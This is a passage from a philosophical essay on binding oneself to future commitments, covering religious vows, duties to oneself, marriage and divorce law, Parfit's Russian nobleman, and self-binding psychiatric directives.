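Aquinas makes an exception for the solemn vow of chastity that monks and nuns take on joining a religious order. He thinks that not even the pope can release them from it, even if their marriage would bring peace to a whole country. He argues that God has consecrated them, and that a consecrated person stays consecrated for life, much as a consecrated chalice does for as long as it remains whole. He thinks the Church can lift the requirement of celibacy for priests because the Church chose to attach it to the priesthood, whereas chastity is essential to being a monk.

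Desmazières (2018) shows in *Towards a Sacralization of Religious Vows?* that Aquinas, in an early work of about 1254, treated a solemn vow as a contract, similar to a sale in which the buyer takes possession. He then believed that the pope or a prelate could release a monk for the sake of a greater good, such as the welfare of the Church or a kingdom. By the time he wrote the *Summa*, some seventeen years later, he held that God's blessing made the vow solemn, so no human being could undo it.

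Desmazières attributes the change largely to disputes at the University of Paris, where clergy outside the religious orders were attacking orders like Aquinas's own, the Dominicans. Aquinas answered them by arguing for the special dignity of religious life. He therefore arrived at his strict view of permanence while defending the kind of institution that people were binding themselves to, though this does not make his later argument wrong. After he joined the Dominicans against his parents' wishes, his brothers kidnapped him and his family confined him for two years, which may have made him sympathetic to strong commitments.

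### Can a person be bound only to themselves?

Someone who makes a vow only to themselves can end it without a prelate's permission, so it is unclear whether the vow ever bound them.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Janis Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, quotes his general conclusion, that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the modern version of the argument, which the philosopher Marcus Singer published in 1959:

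1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up and release the other person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If all three are true, nobody can have a duty to themselves, because they could release themselves from it. Singer thinks that when people promise themselves to give something up, they are only stating their determination to do it.

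Many philosophers who accept duties to oneself follow Kant and reject the first or second premise. They say that no one can waive certain duties. A person can't cancel the duty to respect themselves, for example, because they can't stop mattering. But this reply helps little with vows, because a vow creates a new obligation, much as a contract does, and people can usually waive obligations of that kind.

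Connie Rosati disputes the third premise in *The Importance of Self-Promises*. A borrower still owes money even if the lender could forgive the debt at any moment, and a person who makes a promise to herself is likewise bound until she releases herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosati thinks such a promise stakes a person's authority over herself, rather like swearing on one's honour. Allen Habib gives the example of a sales manager who promises $100 to whoever on her team, herself included, sells the most next week. If she comes first, it is hard to believe that she has no claim to the prize when any other winner would have had one.

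Liberman finds neither of them convincing. She points out that Habib's characters often escape a duty by leaving a role, as a professor escapes marking papers by resigning, which differs from cancelling a promise at will. Releasing oneself may also be too easy for the promise to matter. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, defends the possibility of self-release, but he also thinks that choosing to do what a duty to oneself forbids is enough to waive it. It would then be very hard to break a promise to oneself, because choosing to break it would cancel it.

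Schaab thinks people cannot release themselves from a duty simply by violating it, and gives the example of a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother has ridiculed it. Afterwards the painter blames himself. If destroying the painting had released him from any duty to protect it, he would have nothing to blame himself for.

Paul Schofield compares a person who can waive their own duties to a prisoner who has the keys to his handcuffs. His solution is that we owe duties to ourselves as we are at other times. Suppose someone wants to play video games today but in two months will wish they had worked on a paper. Schofield argues that they owe it to their later self to work, and that they can't waive this duty today because they do not yet have the later self's point of view. Baehni (2023) considers this the first compelling reply to Singer's argument.

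Schaab finds several problems with it. It seems to forbid sensible trade-offs, such as having painful surgery next month to avoid much more pain later, unless our duties to our later selves are much weaker than our duties to others. The later self's wishes can also depend on what the earlier self does. If the person writes the paper, they may grow tired of it and stop caring about the deadline they would otherwise have regretted missing.

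Schofield's account also suits vows badly. A vow is meant to hold the later self to what the earlier self decided, but if the duty were owed to the later self, that self could cancel it. The duty could instead be owed to the earlier self. The Prindle Institute's *New Year’s Resolutions and The Problem of Self-Promising* draws a similar view from Derek Parfit's work, on which breaking a resolution breaks a promise to a past version of oneself. But then nobody could ever release the later self from the vow, because the only person entitled to do so is in the past.

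Schaab answers that people cannot release themselves from duties at will. He draws on Yuliya Kanygina's argument in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) that releasing oneself counts only if it is done autonomously. A scientist who has thought carefully about the risks may release herself from a duty not to harm herself and test a new drug on her own body. A medical student who injects himself with the same drug out of bravado has not released himself from that duty. Schaab adds that a person may owe a duty to themselves in a particular capacity, for instance as a philosopher. Wanting to play video games is not a reason they have as a philosopher, so it doesn't release them from the duty to write.

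Schaab supports this with four imaginary cases. The first is Schofield's, where the later self cannot communicate with the earlier one. In the second, the later self travels back in time and can grant a release in person, and in the third it does so by telepathy. In the fourth, the two points of view belong to one person at one time, as a gamer and as a philosopher. Schaab argues that none of these changes could make a binding duty stop binding. A critic could reasonably object to the telepathy case, because someone with direct access to both points of view looks very much like an ordinary person making up their mind, and it is unclear that either side could refuse the other.

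Even if Schaab and Kanygina are right, a vow to oneself can protect against only some changes of mind. It would hold a monk who is tempted one evening, because giving in would not count as an autonomous release. But if he lost his faith after ten years of study and reflection, he could release himself. That seems good, since a vow that still held him would be a trap, but it also means that a vow to oneself is not really permanent.

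A promise to another person avoids the problem of self-release, because only that person can cancel it. How well it binds in practice depends on how readily they would do so. Muñoz imagines promising someone a lift from the airport, knowing that they will release him if he asks. He thinks this promise gives him no real reason to provide the lift, even though he must ask to be released. Schaab thinks it does give him a reason, because he has to ask. Having to ask is often enough to make people keep their word, but anyone who is serious about binding themselves needs a second party who is prepared to refuse, as Ulysses' crew was.

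### How the Catholic Church stages a lifelong vow

Aquinas recognised that people could make vows too early. He held that children who cannot yet reason cannot make vows, and that parents may cancel the vows of children who can reason but have not reached puberty. He also mentions the year of probation that came before the vows of a religious order. The Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law now sets out a longer process, in which a newcomer first lives in the community as a novice, then takes vows for a limited time, and only then takes vows for life.

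| Stage | Minimum age | Length | How a member can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novitiate | 17 | One to two years, with a possible six-month extension | Freely, at any time |
| Temporary vows | 18 | Three to six years, or up to nine in some cases | Freely when the vows expire; earlier only with permission, for a serious reason |
| Perpetual vows | 21 | Life | Only with permission, for the gravest reasons |

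Nobody can take perpetual vows in a Catholic religious order without first spending at least four years in the novitiate and under temporary vows. The order can also turn people away, and vows made under force, serious fear or deceit are invalid.

A member who wants to leave after perpetual vows writes to the head of the order, who forwards the request with their own opinion and their council's. The Vatican decides for many orders, and the local bishop decides for others. Permission, if granted, releases the member from the vows unless the member declines it when notified. The Church now grants releases that Aquinas, in the *Summa*, thought the pope had no power to grant.

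A novice tries the same life that the vows will require, for long enough to experience boredom and loneliness as well as enthusiasm, and can leave if it goes badly. This is a far better trial than the opioid surgeons' brief test heating, but it is incomplete. People who enter in their twenties learn only what the life is like at that age. Some may come to want children or lose their faith much later, and the permission to leave after taking vows is meant for them.

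### Objections to lifelong vows

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant asks whether a body of clergy could swear an oath to an unchangeable creed, and so keep control of its members and, through them, the people. He thinks such an agreement would be void even if the highest authorities ratified it, because one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its mistakes. He sets a similar limit for individuals, who may put off their own enlightenment for a time but violate a right of humanity if they renounce it, even only for themselves.

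Kant's objection is strong against a vow to hold a belief, because a person who learned that the creed was false would still have to profess it. It is much weaker against a vow of chastity, which a monk can keep whatever he comes to think of it. For the same reason, it is stronger against the devotion edit than against the craving edit.

Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman, argued in the 1790s that contracts for personal relations or services should be legally binding only for a limited time. He thought marriage should end whenever either spouse declares that they want it to, because it fails in its purpose unless both partners' feelings agree with it. John Stuart Mill, who reports this view in *On Liberty* (1859), thinks it too simple. If one person has encouraged another to build a life around relying on them, or if the marriage has produced children, that person has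 obligations to those whom leaving would affect. But Mill does not think these obligations require someone to stay married however unhappy it makes them.

Revolutionary France put similar ideas into law. Under the old monarchy, the state treated monks and nuns who had taken solemn vows as legally dead, so they could not inherit property or marry. In February 1790 the National Assembly ended legal recognition of such vows and allowed members of religious orders to leave by making a declaration to the local authorities. The constitution of 1791 refused to recognise religious vows or any other commitment contrary to natural rights. A law of September 1792 introduced divorce, on the reasoning that a commitment nobody could dissolve would destroy individual liberty.

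A state has good reason to refuse to enforce vows. People can still keep them, and a monk who has lost his faith need not fear the courts. But the French revolutionaries also abolished the orders that took such vows, and in 1792 they closed the remaining convents, which restricted people who wanted to keep their vows. Sixteen members of the Carmelite convent at Compiègne were guillotined in July 1794 after trying to carry on their religious life together.

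Liberman argues that it is rational to make a vow only if it depends on a role or identity that the person can give up. On her account, vows can be strict without holding people to commitments that no longer make sense to them. She compares this to a law against cycling on the pavement. A cyclist can obey the law by getting off, break it by riding on, or escape it by moving into the road. Similarly, a young Southern Baptist might vow to abstain from sex before marriage and years later reason her way to a different faith. If she then has sex, she has not broken her vow, because it applied to her only as a Southern Baptist.

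This also means that, before making the vow, people should be ready to give up the role. Kim Davis became a county clerk in Kentucky in January 2015, when the US Supreme Court was already considering same-sex marriage. She later refused to issue marriage licences because she did not want to give them to same-sex couples. In Liberman's view, Davis should have foreseen the risk when she took her oath, and she should have resigned once the law changed.

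Liberman's solution works best for roles with a clear exit, like a job. If people can redefine their roles whenever they like, the vow loses its strictness. In her view, a couple who agree to an open marriage exchange one kind of marriage for another. But the exchange has to involve something fundamental to the relationship, so she would not accept the same excuse from someone who vowed always to support their spouse and then claimed to have switched to a marriage that excluded supporting the spouse's cooking.

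### Marriages that are harder to leave

Married people vow to be faithful for as long as they are married, so how binding the vow is depends on how hard it is to divorce. The Catholic Church makes it hardest. It holds that no human authority can dissolve a consummated marriage between two baptised people, although spouses may separate, and Church courts can find that a marriage was never valid. Civil law in most countries makes divorce easier.

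In 1997 Louisiana began letting couples choose a stricter form of marriage called covenant marriage, and Arizona and Arkansas later did the same. Couples who choose it must have counselling before the wedding and promise to seek it again if they run into trouble. Spouses in an ordinary Louisiana marriage could divorce after living apart for six months, without proving fault. Ending a covenant marriage requires either proof of a serious wrong, such as adultery or abuse, or two years of living apart.

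Only about 1 or 2 per cent of couples marrying in Louisiana chose a covenant marriage, a far smaller share than accepted the savings lock or the stop-smoking contract in the Philippines. The comparison is rough, because many couples had probably never heard of the option. Most people about to marry expect to stay married, so they may see little need for protection against wanting to leave. Choosing a covenant marriage also means admitting to one's future spouse that one has thought about divorce.

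Steven Nock, Laura Sanchez and James Wright studied newlyweds in covenant and standard marriages for their book *Covenant Marriage* (2008). Covenant couples divorced less often, but they were also more religious and held more traditional views of marriage, which accounts for much of the gap. Voluntary commitments often pose this difficulty, since the people who sign up may be those who least need to. Even without this problem, a low divorce rate would be ambiguous. Some couples may have stayed together because counselling helped them, and others because they did not want to wait two years for a divorce.

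Changes to laws that apply to everyone provide better evidence about the effects of being able to leave. From around 1970, many American states began to allow unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. Because states did this at different times, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers could compare changes in states that had reformed with changes in states that had not in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006). They found that suicide among women fell by about 8 to 16 per cent after the reforms, with no clear change among men. Domestic violence fell by roughly 30 per cent, and there was some evidence that fewer women were murdered by their partners.

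Their explanation is that being able to leave helps even people who stay, because a husband has more reason to treat his wife well if she can leave without his consent. The evidence on violence is weaker than the evidence on suicide, because it comes from two national surveys about a decade apart, and other things could have changed in the reforming states during that time. Still, the results are consistent with each other and suggest that making marriage harder to leave can seriously harm the people treated worst in it.

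Jonathan Gruber, however, found in *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?* (2004) that people who grew up under unilateral divorce laws had less education and lower family incomes as adults, and were more likely to die by suicide. Children depend on their parents' marriage vows but have no power to enforce or waive them. The two studies are compatible, since the same reform may have protected some wives while making life worse for some children. That possibility supports Mill's point that the spouses' own wishes cannot settle the whole question.

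### Changing the feelings behind the vow

People who marry often promise to love each other for life, though nobody can love someone simply by deciding to. In *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage* (2008), Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg propose that couples could use drugs to help keep that promise. They argue that human pair-bonding evolved when lives were much shorter, so it is unsurprising that love often fades before death. Experiments on voles, some species of which form lasting pairs, had shown that hormones such as oxytocin and vasopressin affect bonding. Savulescu and Sandberg suggest that similar treatments might strengthen attachment between human partners. They see no important moral difference between taking such a drug and influencing one's feelings by other means, such as marriage counselling or a glass of wine.

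Research has not yet shown that oxytocin can sustain love for decades. In a 2009 study of 47 couples, Beate Ditzen and colleagues reported that those given oxytocin as a nasal spray communicated more positively while discussing a disagreement than those given a placebo, but this was a short-term effect. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles genetically engineered to lack the oxytocin receptor still formed pairs, so the hormone is less essential to bonding than many researchers had thought.

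Sven Nyholm argues in *Love Troubles* (2015) that even if the drugs work, a drug-induced attachment would not give us what we value, because when we want someone to love us, we want the attachment to come from that person. This objection is stronger against a drug that creates love than against one that helps a couple keep the love they already have. Savulescu and Sandberg could also reply that deciding to take the drug out of concern for one's partner is itself a sign of love.

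More worryingly, the drug could keep people in bad marriages. If a woman whose husband mistreats her takes a drug that renews her affection for him, she may lose the feeling that would have made her leave. Stevenson and Wolfers's results suggest that this could be dangerous, since the possibility of a wife leaving seems to restrain some husbands. Brian Earp and colleagues, including Savulescu and Sandberg, later discussed the opposite use of such drugs, to help people fall out of love with someone who harms them.

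The proposed treatment differs from everything else in this section because it supports the vow by changing what the person wants. It resembles the devotion edit in that respect, but its effects would wear off like those of an anti-craving drug, so someone who doubted their marriage could stop taking it for a few months and see how they felt.

A vow alone does not prevent such doubts. A monk may spend years longing for a family, and a spouse in a covenant marriage may be impatient for the two years to pass. Most of these commitments can also be ended, through permission from the Church, a divorce court or a change of role.

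## Whether the earlier or the later self has authority

The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, which causes trouble when he asked for the promise because he expected to change his mind. The best-known example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals. He asks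 her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

### Is he the same man?

Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably refuse her middle-aged husband, even though he is thinking clearly. If someone makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend can ignore him because addiction clouds his judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Ulysses' judgement. But most people believe that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him, whatever they promised. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can believe that she is still bound only if she believes that the man releasing her is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise.

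On Parfit's view, she can believe this without being mistaken. He holds that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. Psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, can be stronger or weaker. Where they have become weak, people naturally speak of an earlier and a later self almost as if they were two people. (Elsewhere in this discussion, the terms mean only one person before and after a change.) The wife loves the young man she married and thinks of her promise as made to him. Since he is no longer there to release her, she is like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

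Parfit claims that the wife may sincerely see her husband's life as divided in two, and that this may describe it better than simply calling him the same man. He does not think that every change of mind produces a new self. He admits that there are no fixed criteria for when one does, and that a man who robbed a bank this morning can't plausibly blame his past self.

Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promises for the sake of argument and finds that it works against the wife. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man cannot commit the middle-aged one, yet he has signed away an inheritance that the middle-aged man will receive. Parfit needs the two selves to be different enough that the older man cannot release the wife, but similar enough that the younger man can dispose of his property.

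Beck also points out that after twenty years the wife may be a new self, in which case the promise no longer binds her. If she has changed only partly, her obligation is weaker. But her husband has also changed only partly. He still has many of the same memories and traits, and she made her promise to the whole young man, not just to the socialist in him, so he keeps some of his right to release her. Beck adds that if her first husband no longer exists, she is his widow and has no veto, because the document gives one only to his wife.

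The joke about the widow has a serious point, since Parfit's way of speaking would weaken every long promise, including the marriage itself. The complaint about the inheritance is a stronger objection to the story. The young man could have avoided this objection by waiting until he owned the land to give it away, but he fears he won't want to by then.

The choice of cause may also influence readers' judgment. A young landowner might instead make his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, then come to believe, after years of living among the peasants, that the land ought to be theirs. Few people would admire her for refusing him. If we judge the two wives differently, it is probably because of our views on land reform, since the promises have the same form.

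Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit, starts from action instead of memory. Even at a single moment, a person has conflicting motives but only one body to act with, so she has to settle on one course of action. She also has to coordinate her actions over time, because careers, friendships and most other things that matter to people take years. Korsgaard concludes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead". She compares a person to a state, which a group of people forms by adopting a way of making decisions together, without needing any deeper fact to unite them.

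She returned to the Russian in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she argues that the young man treats his older self as an enemy, predicting what he will want and planning how to defeat him, instead of treating the older man's will as his own. If he has good reasons to give up the land, he should expect them still to be good reasons later and commit himself to acting on them. But if he might learn something that changes the case, he shouldn't prevent himself from acting on it.

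A defender of the young man could answer that comfort changes people's opinions without giving them any reasons. A man who has lived for years on the income from an estate has a strong motive to decide that socialism was a youthful fancy, and guarding against that is similar to hiding the cigarettes. Korsgaard's earlier paper gives this answer some support, because she thinks that beliefs and desires a person has actively arrived at are more truly theirs than those that have simply arisen in them. The older man's authority then depends on how he came to his new opinions, and the wife can't tell that from the fact that he has them.

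### Franklin-Hall's condition

Andrew Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, offers a test that does not depend on whether there are two selves. Under this test, a person has authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will when she makes it expresses, better than her later will does, "the values that remain attributable to her" at that later time.

The later person's values are the ones that matter. The earlier self has no right to rule from the past, and her instructions count only because they may be a better guide to what she still cares about than what she now says. A contract therefore binds only insofar as it reflects what she still cares about. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a contract could meet it and still fail for another reason, such as fraud. It is also a matter of degree, so a contract could bind on one point but not on another. Because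 the test depends on her later values, nobody can be certain when signing that the contract will pass.

The answer depends on when a value still belongs to someone who no longer voices it. In an article on dementia in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), Franklin-Hall imagines Mr Amato, who walks around the common areas of his care home half undressed. He seems not to mind, but he used to think that privacy and propriety were part of living with dignity. Franklin-Hall holds that Mr Amato is answerable for losing this value only if he can still understand what he used to value and why, and reflect on it critically. If he can, he has revised the value and it is no longer his. If he can't, it remains his last authentic verdict, even though he now cares about other things, such as his friends in the home. Franklin-Hall considers what is good for a patient and sets aside the question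 of who may decide, but the distinction carries over fairly naturally to self-binding.

A woman with bipolar disorder, while well, asks for hospital treatment if she starts sleeping three hours a night and planning to spend her savings. When this happens, she refuses to go and says she has never felt better. The illness has pushed aside her attachment to her job and her solvency, which she has not rejected on reflection, and in a few weeks she will probably be horrified by what she has spent. Her earlier instructions express her values better, so the condition is met. But the condition may not be met for every instruction. If she objects to one drug because it makes her hands shake and she can't play the piano, her refusal may express her lasting values well, and her doctors should look for another drug.

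After a conversion, the later self usually has authority. Suppose a young atheist makes his family promise to keep him out of any religious order, whatever he says later. Ten years on, after much reading and argument, he comes to believe in God and wants to become a monk. He can explain what he used to think and why he now thinks it wrong. He has revised his values, and the promise has no authority over him. If recruiters had instead converted him in two weeks while hardly letting him sleep, his family might be right to hold him to the agreement, but only until he had rested and talked to his friends. His authority depends on whether he can answer for the change, and he may be able to do so even if it was sudden.

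Slow political change is the hardest of these cases, because there may be no moment at which the person revises anything. Pettigrew quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on some people's "dreary safari" from left to right as they age. The Russian may have seen a neighbour's experiment with land reform fail, and he may also have grown fond of his house. If he can say what he once believed and why he has given it up, Franklin-Hall's condition favours him, and his wife should release him. If he still believes that the peasants have a right to the land but can't bear to part with it, the document expresses his values better than his request does.

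His wife can find out which it is, at least roughly, by asking him. That is an improvement on trying to decide whether her husband has ceased to exist. But she has to judge his answer, and if she loved the young socialist, she will be tempted to hear his arguments against socialism as excuses.

### Authentic wishes, second thoughts and fair terms

Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, reach a similar view of psychiatric patients for a different reason. They think a contract protects the guidance a person gets from her deepest concerns, the ones that make her who she is. They therefore reject the claim, often made by supporters of these contracts, that the contracts help patients govern themselves. On this view, a patient can be true to herself while others hold her to an earlier decision.

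This view works for the woman with mania, whose deepest concerns persist through the episode. It helps less with the atheist who becomes a monk. His faith may now matter to him as deeply as anything ever has, so someone who favours his old concerns needs a further reason to call them more authentic. The view also leaves open who decides which concerns are deepest when the patient disagrees with the doctor.

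Other philosophers put more weight on the later decision. According to Zak Kopeikin, Jennifer Radden agrees that being free to bind oneself is a central expression of autonomy, but she thinks that changing one's mind is one too. He also notes Ronald Dworkin's stricter rule that a person's present autonomy overrides her earlier autonomy as long as she is competent. Under that rule, the Russian would get his land back and the monk would get his monastery back. A patient who is beginning to relapse could also override her earlier decision if she can still pass a test of competence, which would defeat many of the contracts that patients want.

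Radden's view is less tidy and probably closer to what most people think. If binding oneself and changing one's mind are both exercises of autonomy, neither takes priority for that reason alone. Even a justified binding then involves some loss of autonomy, and the loss is greater the longer the binding lasts.

Jeff Sebo, in *The Just Soul*, treats the conflict as a question of fairness. He imagines a poet who gets up early and seldom drinks, and Doug, a punk musician who starts his day with a six-pack of beer and goes to bed at dawn. An evil scientist destroys their bodies and puts both personalities into a single new body, which the poet controls from six in the morning and Doug from six in the evening. Neither remembers what the other does, and each could ruin the other's life. Sebo thinks it would clearly be wrong for Doug to have their shared face tattooed and threaten worse unless the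 poet obeyed him.

The scientist then makes them more alike, one step at a time. They come to share memories, then many beliefs and desires, and finally a single life story, so that each uses "I" for the whole person and describes the other as how he feels at night or by day. By the end they are much like an ordinary person who wants an early start in the morning and a late party in the evening. Sebo argues that none of these steps removed their duty to treat each other fairly. That duty arose because they had different aims, shared the same limited resources, and could help or harm each other, conditions that John Rawls called the circumstances of justice. The day self and the night self should therefore agree on fair terms, and may force each other only as far as needed to enforce them. Because they share so much, this still allows them to interfere with each other far more than friends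 may.

Bargaining with one's other self is good advice for someone with recurring temptations. Pouring away all the beer every night and giving nothing in return looks less like self-control if one imagines doing it to a housemate. The day self and the night self alternate, so each has something to offer the other and something to fear from it. The advice fits the Russian less well, because the young man has power over his older self, who can do nothing to him in return except undo his work. Parfit made the same point about future selves in general, comparing them to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests therefore need protection.

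These disagreements raise what Pettigrew calls the problem of the unit of autonomy, which is whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. An action that removes options from a later self seems to reduce that self's autonomy, particularly if it would have chosen one of them. But if the unit is the whole person, someone who binds himself may be directing his own life in a way he will largely endorse. One could say that both have autonomy, selves at a time and persons over a life. Pettigrew replies that a self, understood as whatever lasts from one change of preferences to the next, may endure for years, and that we would still need to know which kind of autonomy takes precedence when they conflict.

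Pettigrew suggests averaging as a rule for rational choice, not for autonomy. The present self should weigh how much its past and future selves value each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest weighted average. Suppose the young Russian values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and the older man's values are the reverse. If *w* is the weight on the older man's values, giving the land away scores 10(1 − *w*) and keeping it scores 10*w*, so he should keep it whenever *w* is more than a half. This makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because the answer depends on the weight. Pettigrew leaves open whether the deciding self should count for more, and whether past selves should count at all.

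### Directives that patients write against their own refusal

People with recurrent psychiatric illness face this problem in practice. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) describes Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia who is well on medication. After a long time without symptoms, she decides she no longer needs it, stops taking it, and becomes suspicious and then paranoid. She disappears, lives on the streets, and is eventually arrested. A police officer takes her to hospital, the medication works, and she returns to her job, but in time it all happens again. Relapse is common. When the charity SANE surveyed 108 people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, almost seven in ten had relapsed at least once, and 93 per cent of those worried about relapsing again.

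While she is well, Lucy could write a self-binding directive that describes the signs that she is becoming ill, says what treatment she wants, and asks the doctors to give it even if she objects. An ordinary advance directive records a patient's wishes for a time when she cannot decide. In the harder cases, which Phil Bielby calls "competence-insensitive" in *Ulysses arrangements in psychiatric treatment*, the patient changes her mind while still competent. These cases matter because the best time to treat a relapse is when it is starting, a stage Standing and Lawlor call spiralling, and the patient can often still pass a legal test of competence then.

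They give several arguments for holding her to the directive anyway. Competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent when she refuses but much less so than when she signed. Doctors could compare her competence at the two times, or require more competence than usual before letting her overturn a carefully considered plan. Doctors should also ask which decision better fits what she finds meaningful in life. Doing nothing is not automatically safer, because allowing a harm can in some cases be as wrong as causing one.

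Their remaining argument is that the binding is temporary. If someone is walking onto a damaged bridge and can't hear a warning, it is right to stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Similarly, Ulysses' crew could have told him that he was free to sail back to the Sirens later if he still wanted to. A patient who has recovered can change or cancel the directive.

The signs of spiralling can be hard to tell from an ordinary change of heart. Standing and Lawlor's list includes new priorities, unusual thoughts and a change in personality, which would also describe the atheist who decides to enter a monastery. The list is useful for a patient with a known pattern of relapse, but a doctor who uses it may start to mistake any disagreement for illness.

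The Netherlands has gone further than most countries in giving such directives legal force. Its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since January 2020, lets a patient draw one up with the clinician responsible for their care. The patient specifies when compulsory treatment should begin, what it should consist of and how long it may last. A psychiatrist who is not treating them confirms that the patient is able to make the decision. When the specified circumstances arise, a judge still has to authorise the treatment.

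Many of the people who might use these directives want them. In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues published an analysis of survey answers from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder, of whom 463 (82 per cent) were in favour. Among the supporters, 89 per cent said their main reason was that illness distorted their thinking. Another 37 people were ambivalent, mostly because they doubted that the directives would work in practice. The 65 opponents mentioned the same doubts, as well as human rights and what they saw as a contradiction in the idea.

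People who fill in a long questionnaire are mostly well at the time, so the survey largely records what earlier selves think. But these earlier selves are unusually qualified to judge what the later self did, because they have already been that self, in some cases many times, and are now well again.

There is much less evidence about what happens when doctors carry the directives out. In *Steering clear of Akrasia*, Brenna, Chen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature on agreements in which patients give up their ability to object later, and found a confusing variety of names and little clarity about what the agreements contain. Another 2023 review, by Lucy Stephenson and colleagues, collected the reasons for and against self-binding directives in 50 articles. The reasons in favour included promoting the patient's autonomy and the reasons against included diminishing it, as one would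 expect if writers differed on what the unit of autonomy is.

In interviews that Matthé Scholten and colleagues published in 2023, Dutch patients and professionals saw benefits in early treatment and in involving people the patient trusts. They also said that few people knew about the directives or got help writing them, that staff couldn't find them in a crisis, and that the contents went out of date. Some worried that others might pressure a patient to sign. An outdated directive may hold a patient to a treatment she would no longer choose even when well.

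It is also uncertain how much the binding adds. In 2019 Emma Molyneaux and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of crisis plans, most of which could not override a patient's refusal, and found about a quarter fewer compulsory admissions among patients with a plan. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a patient and a doctor discussing the next relapse.

### Choosing to be manic

In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a 62-year-old man who had electrodes implanted in his brain to treat severe Parkinson's disease. The stimulation let him move much better, but it also made him manic. He ran up serious debts and could no longer make sound decisions, and medication did not help. When the doctors changed the settings, the mania went and his judgement came back, but he was too disabled to leave his bed. While clear-headed, he chose to go back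 to the stimulation that made him manic.

The doctors could find no stimulation setting that left the patient both clear-headed and mobile. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric hospital with it on, mobile but manic. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, when he was competent to decide. He chose to have it on and moved to a psychiatric ward.

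Lucy's directive protects her clear-headed self from her ill one, whereas this man, while clear-headed, decided that he would rather not be. Anyone who thinks the competent self should always have authority has to accept that it may use that authority to give up competence. The case is also awkward for the idea of authenticity, because a sober and considered judgement about what mattered most to him led him into a state in which his judgements would be neither sober nor considered.

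Neither of his selves was a neutral judge, since he made the decision while lying in bed unable to move and lived with it while manic and presumably enjoying himself. But the doctors could always turn the stimulator off again and ask him. If he had changed his mind about the ward, he would then be competent to say so, even though he might never have raised the matter while manic.

### When no refusal arises

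Suppose the young Russian had been able to edit his own values. He makes his socialism permanent and removes his ability to want to lose it, so he doesn't need a document or a promise from his wife. In middle age he gladly hands over the land. Because his younger and older selves agree, neither overrules the other, and his wife never has to choose between them.

Avoiding the quarrel would be a real benefit if its only cause would have been his growing love of comfort. But he might instead have learned that the plots were too small to feed a family, and wanted to use the estate differently. The edited man is content either way, so nobody can tell from his contentment which quarrel he avoided. Entrenching the edit also makes a difference only if he would otherwise have come to want his old openness back. If he wouldn't have, a reversible edit would have done just as well. So entrenchment achieves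 something only when it prevents a refusal, which leaves us no refusal to examine.

Franklin-Hall's condition doesn't strictly apply to the missing refusal, because it concerns agreements to ignore a later attempt to cancel, and here no one makes that attempt. One can still ask whether the refusal that would have formed would have expressed the mind's lasting values. This question has a fairly good answer for the craving edit, since the mind's other values are still in place and a wish to have the craving back would seldom serve them. After the devotion edit, however, the values attributable to the mind include the devotion itself, so any wish to be rid of it will look like a lapse.

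His article on dementia gives old values a little more protection. A mind that can no longer reflect critically on an old value has not revised it, so the value might remain its own, and its friends could have reason to act on it. But this mind, unlike Mr Amato, chose its loss. If it thought hard about a craving, rejected it and then deleted it, it clearly revised that value. If it installed devotion to a community that later turned cruel, it never judged the cruelty. Its friends could ask what it would once have said, as Mr Amato's children can, but they would be speaking for a mind that disagreed with them.

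Parfit's remark about future generations also points to the later self's interests. He holds that it is wrong to treat one's future self in any way that it would be wrong to treat someone else. So a devotion that made the later self's life worse would be wrong even if that self never complained. But this doesn't protect the self that would have refused, because that self never exists, and it is hard to see how anyone can wrong a person who never exists. Van Willigenburg and Delaere's view doesn't protect that self either, because a successful devotion edit puts the devotion among the deepest concerns that they want to protect.

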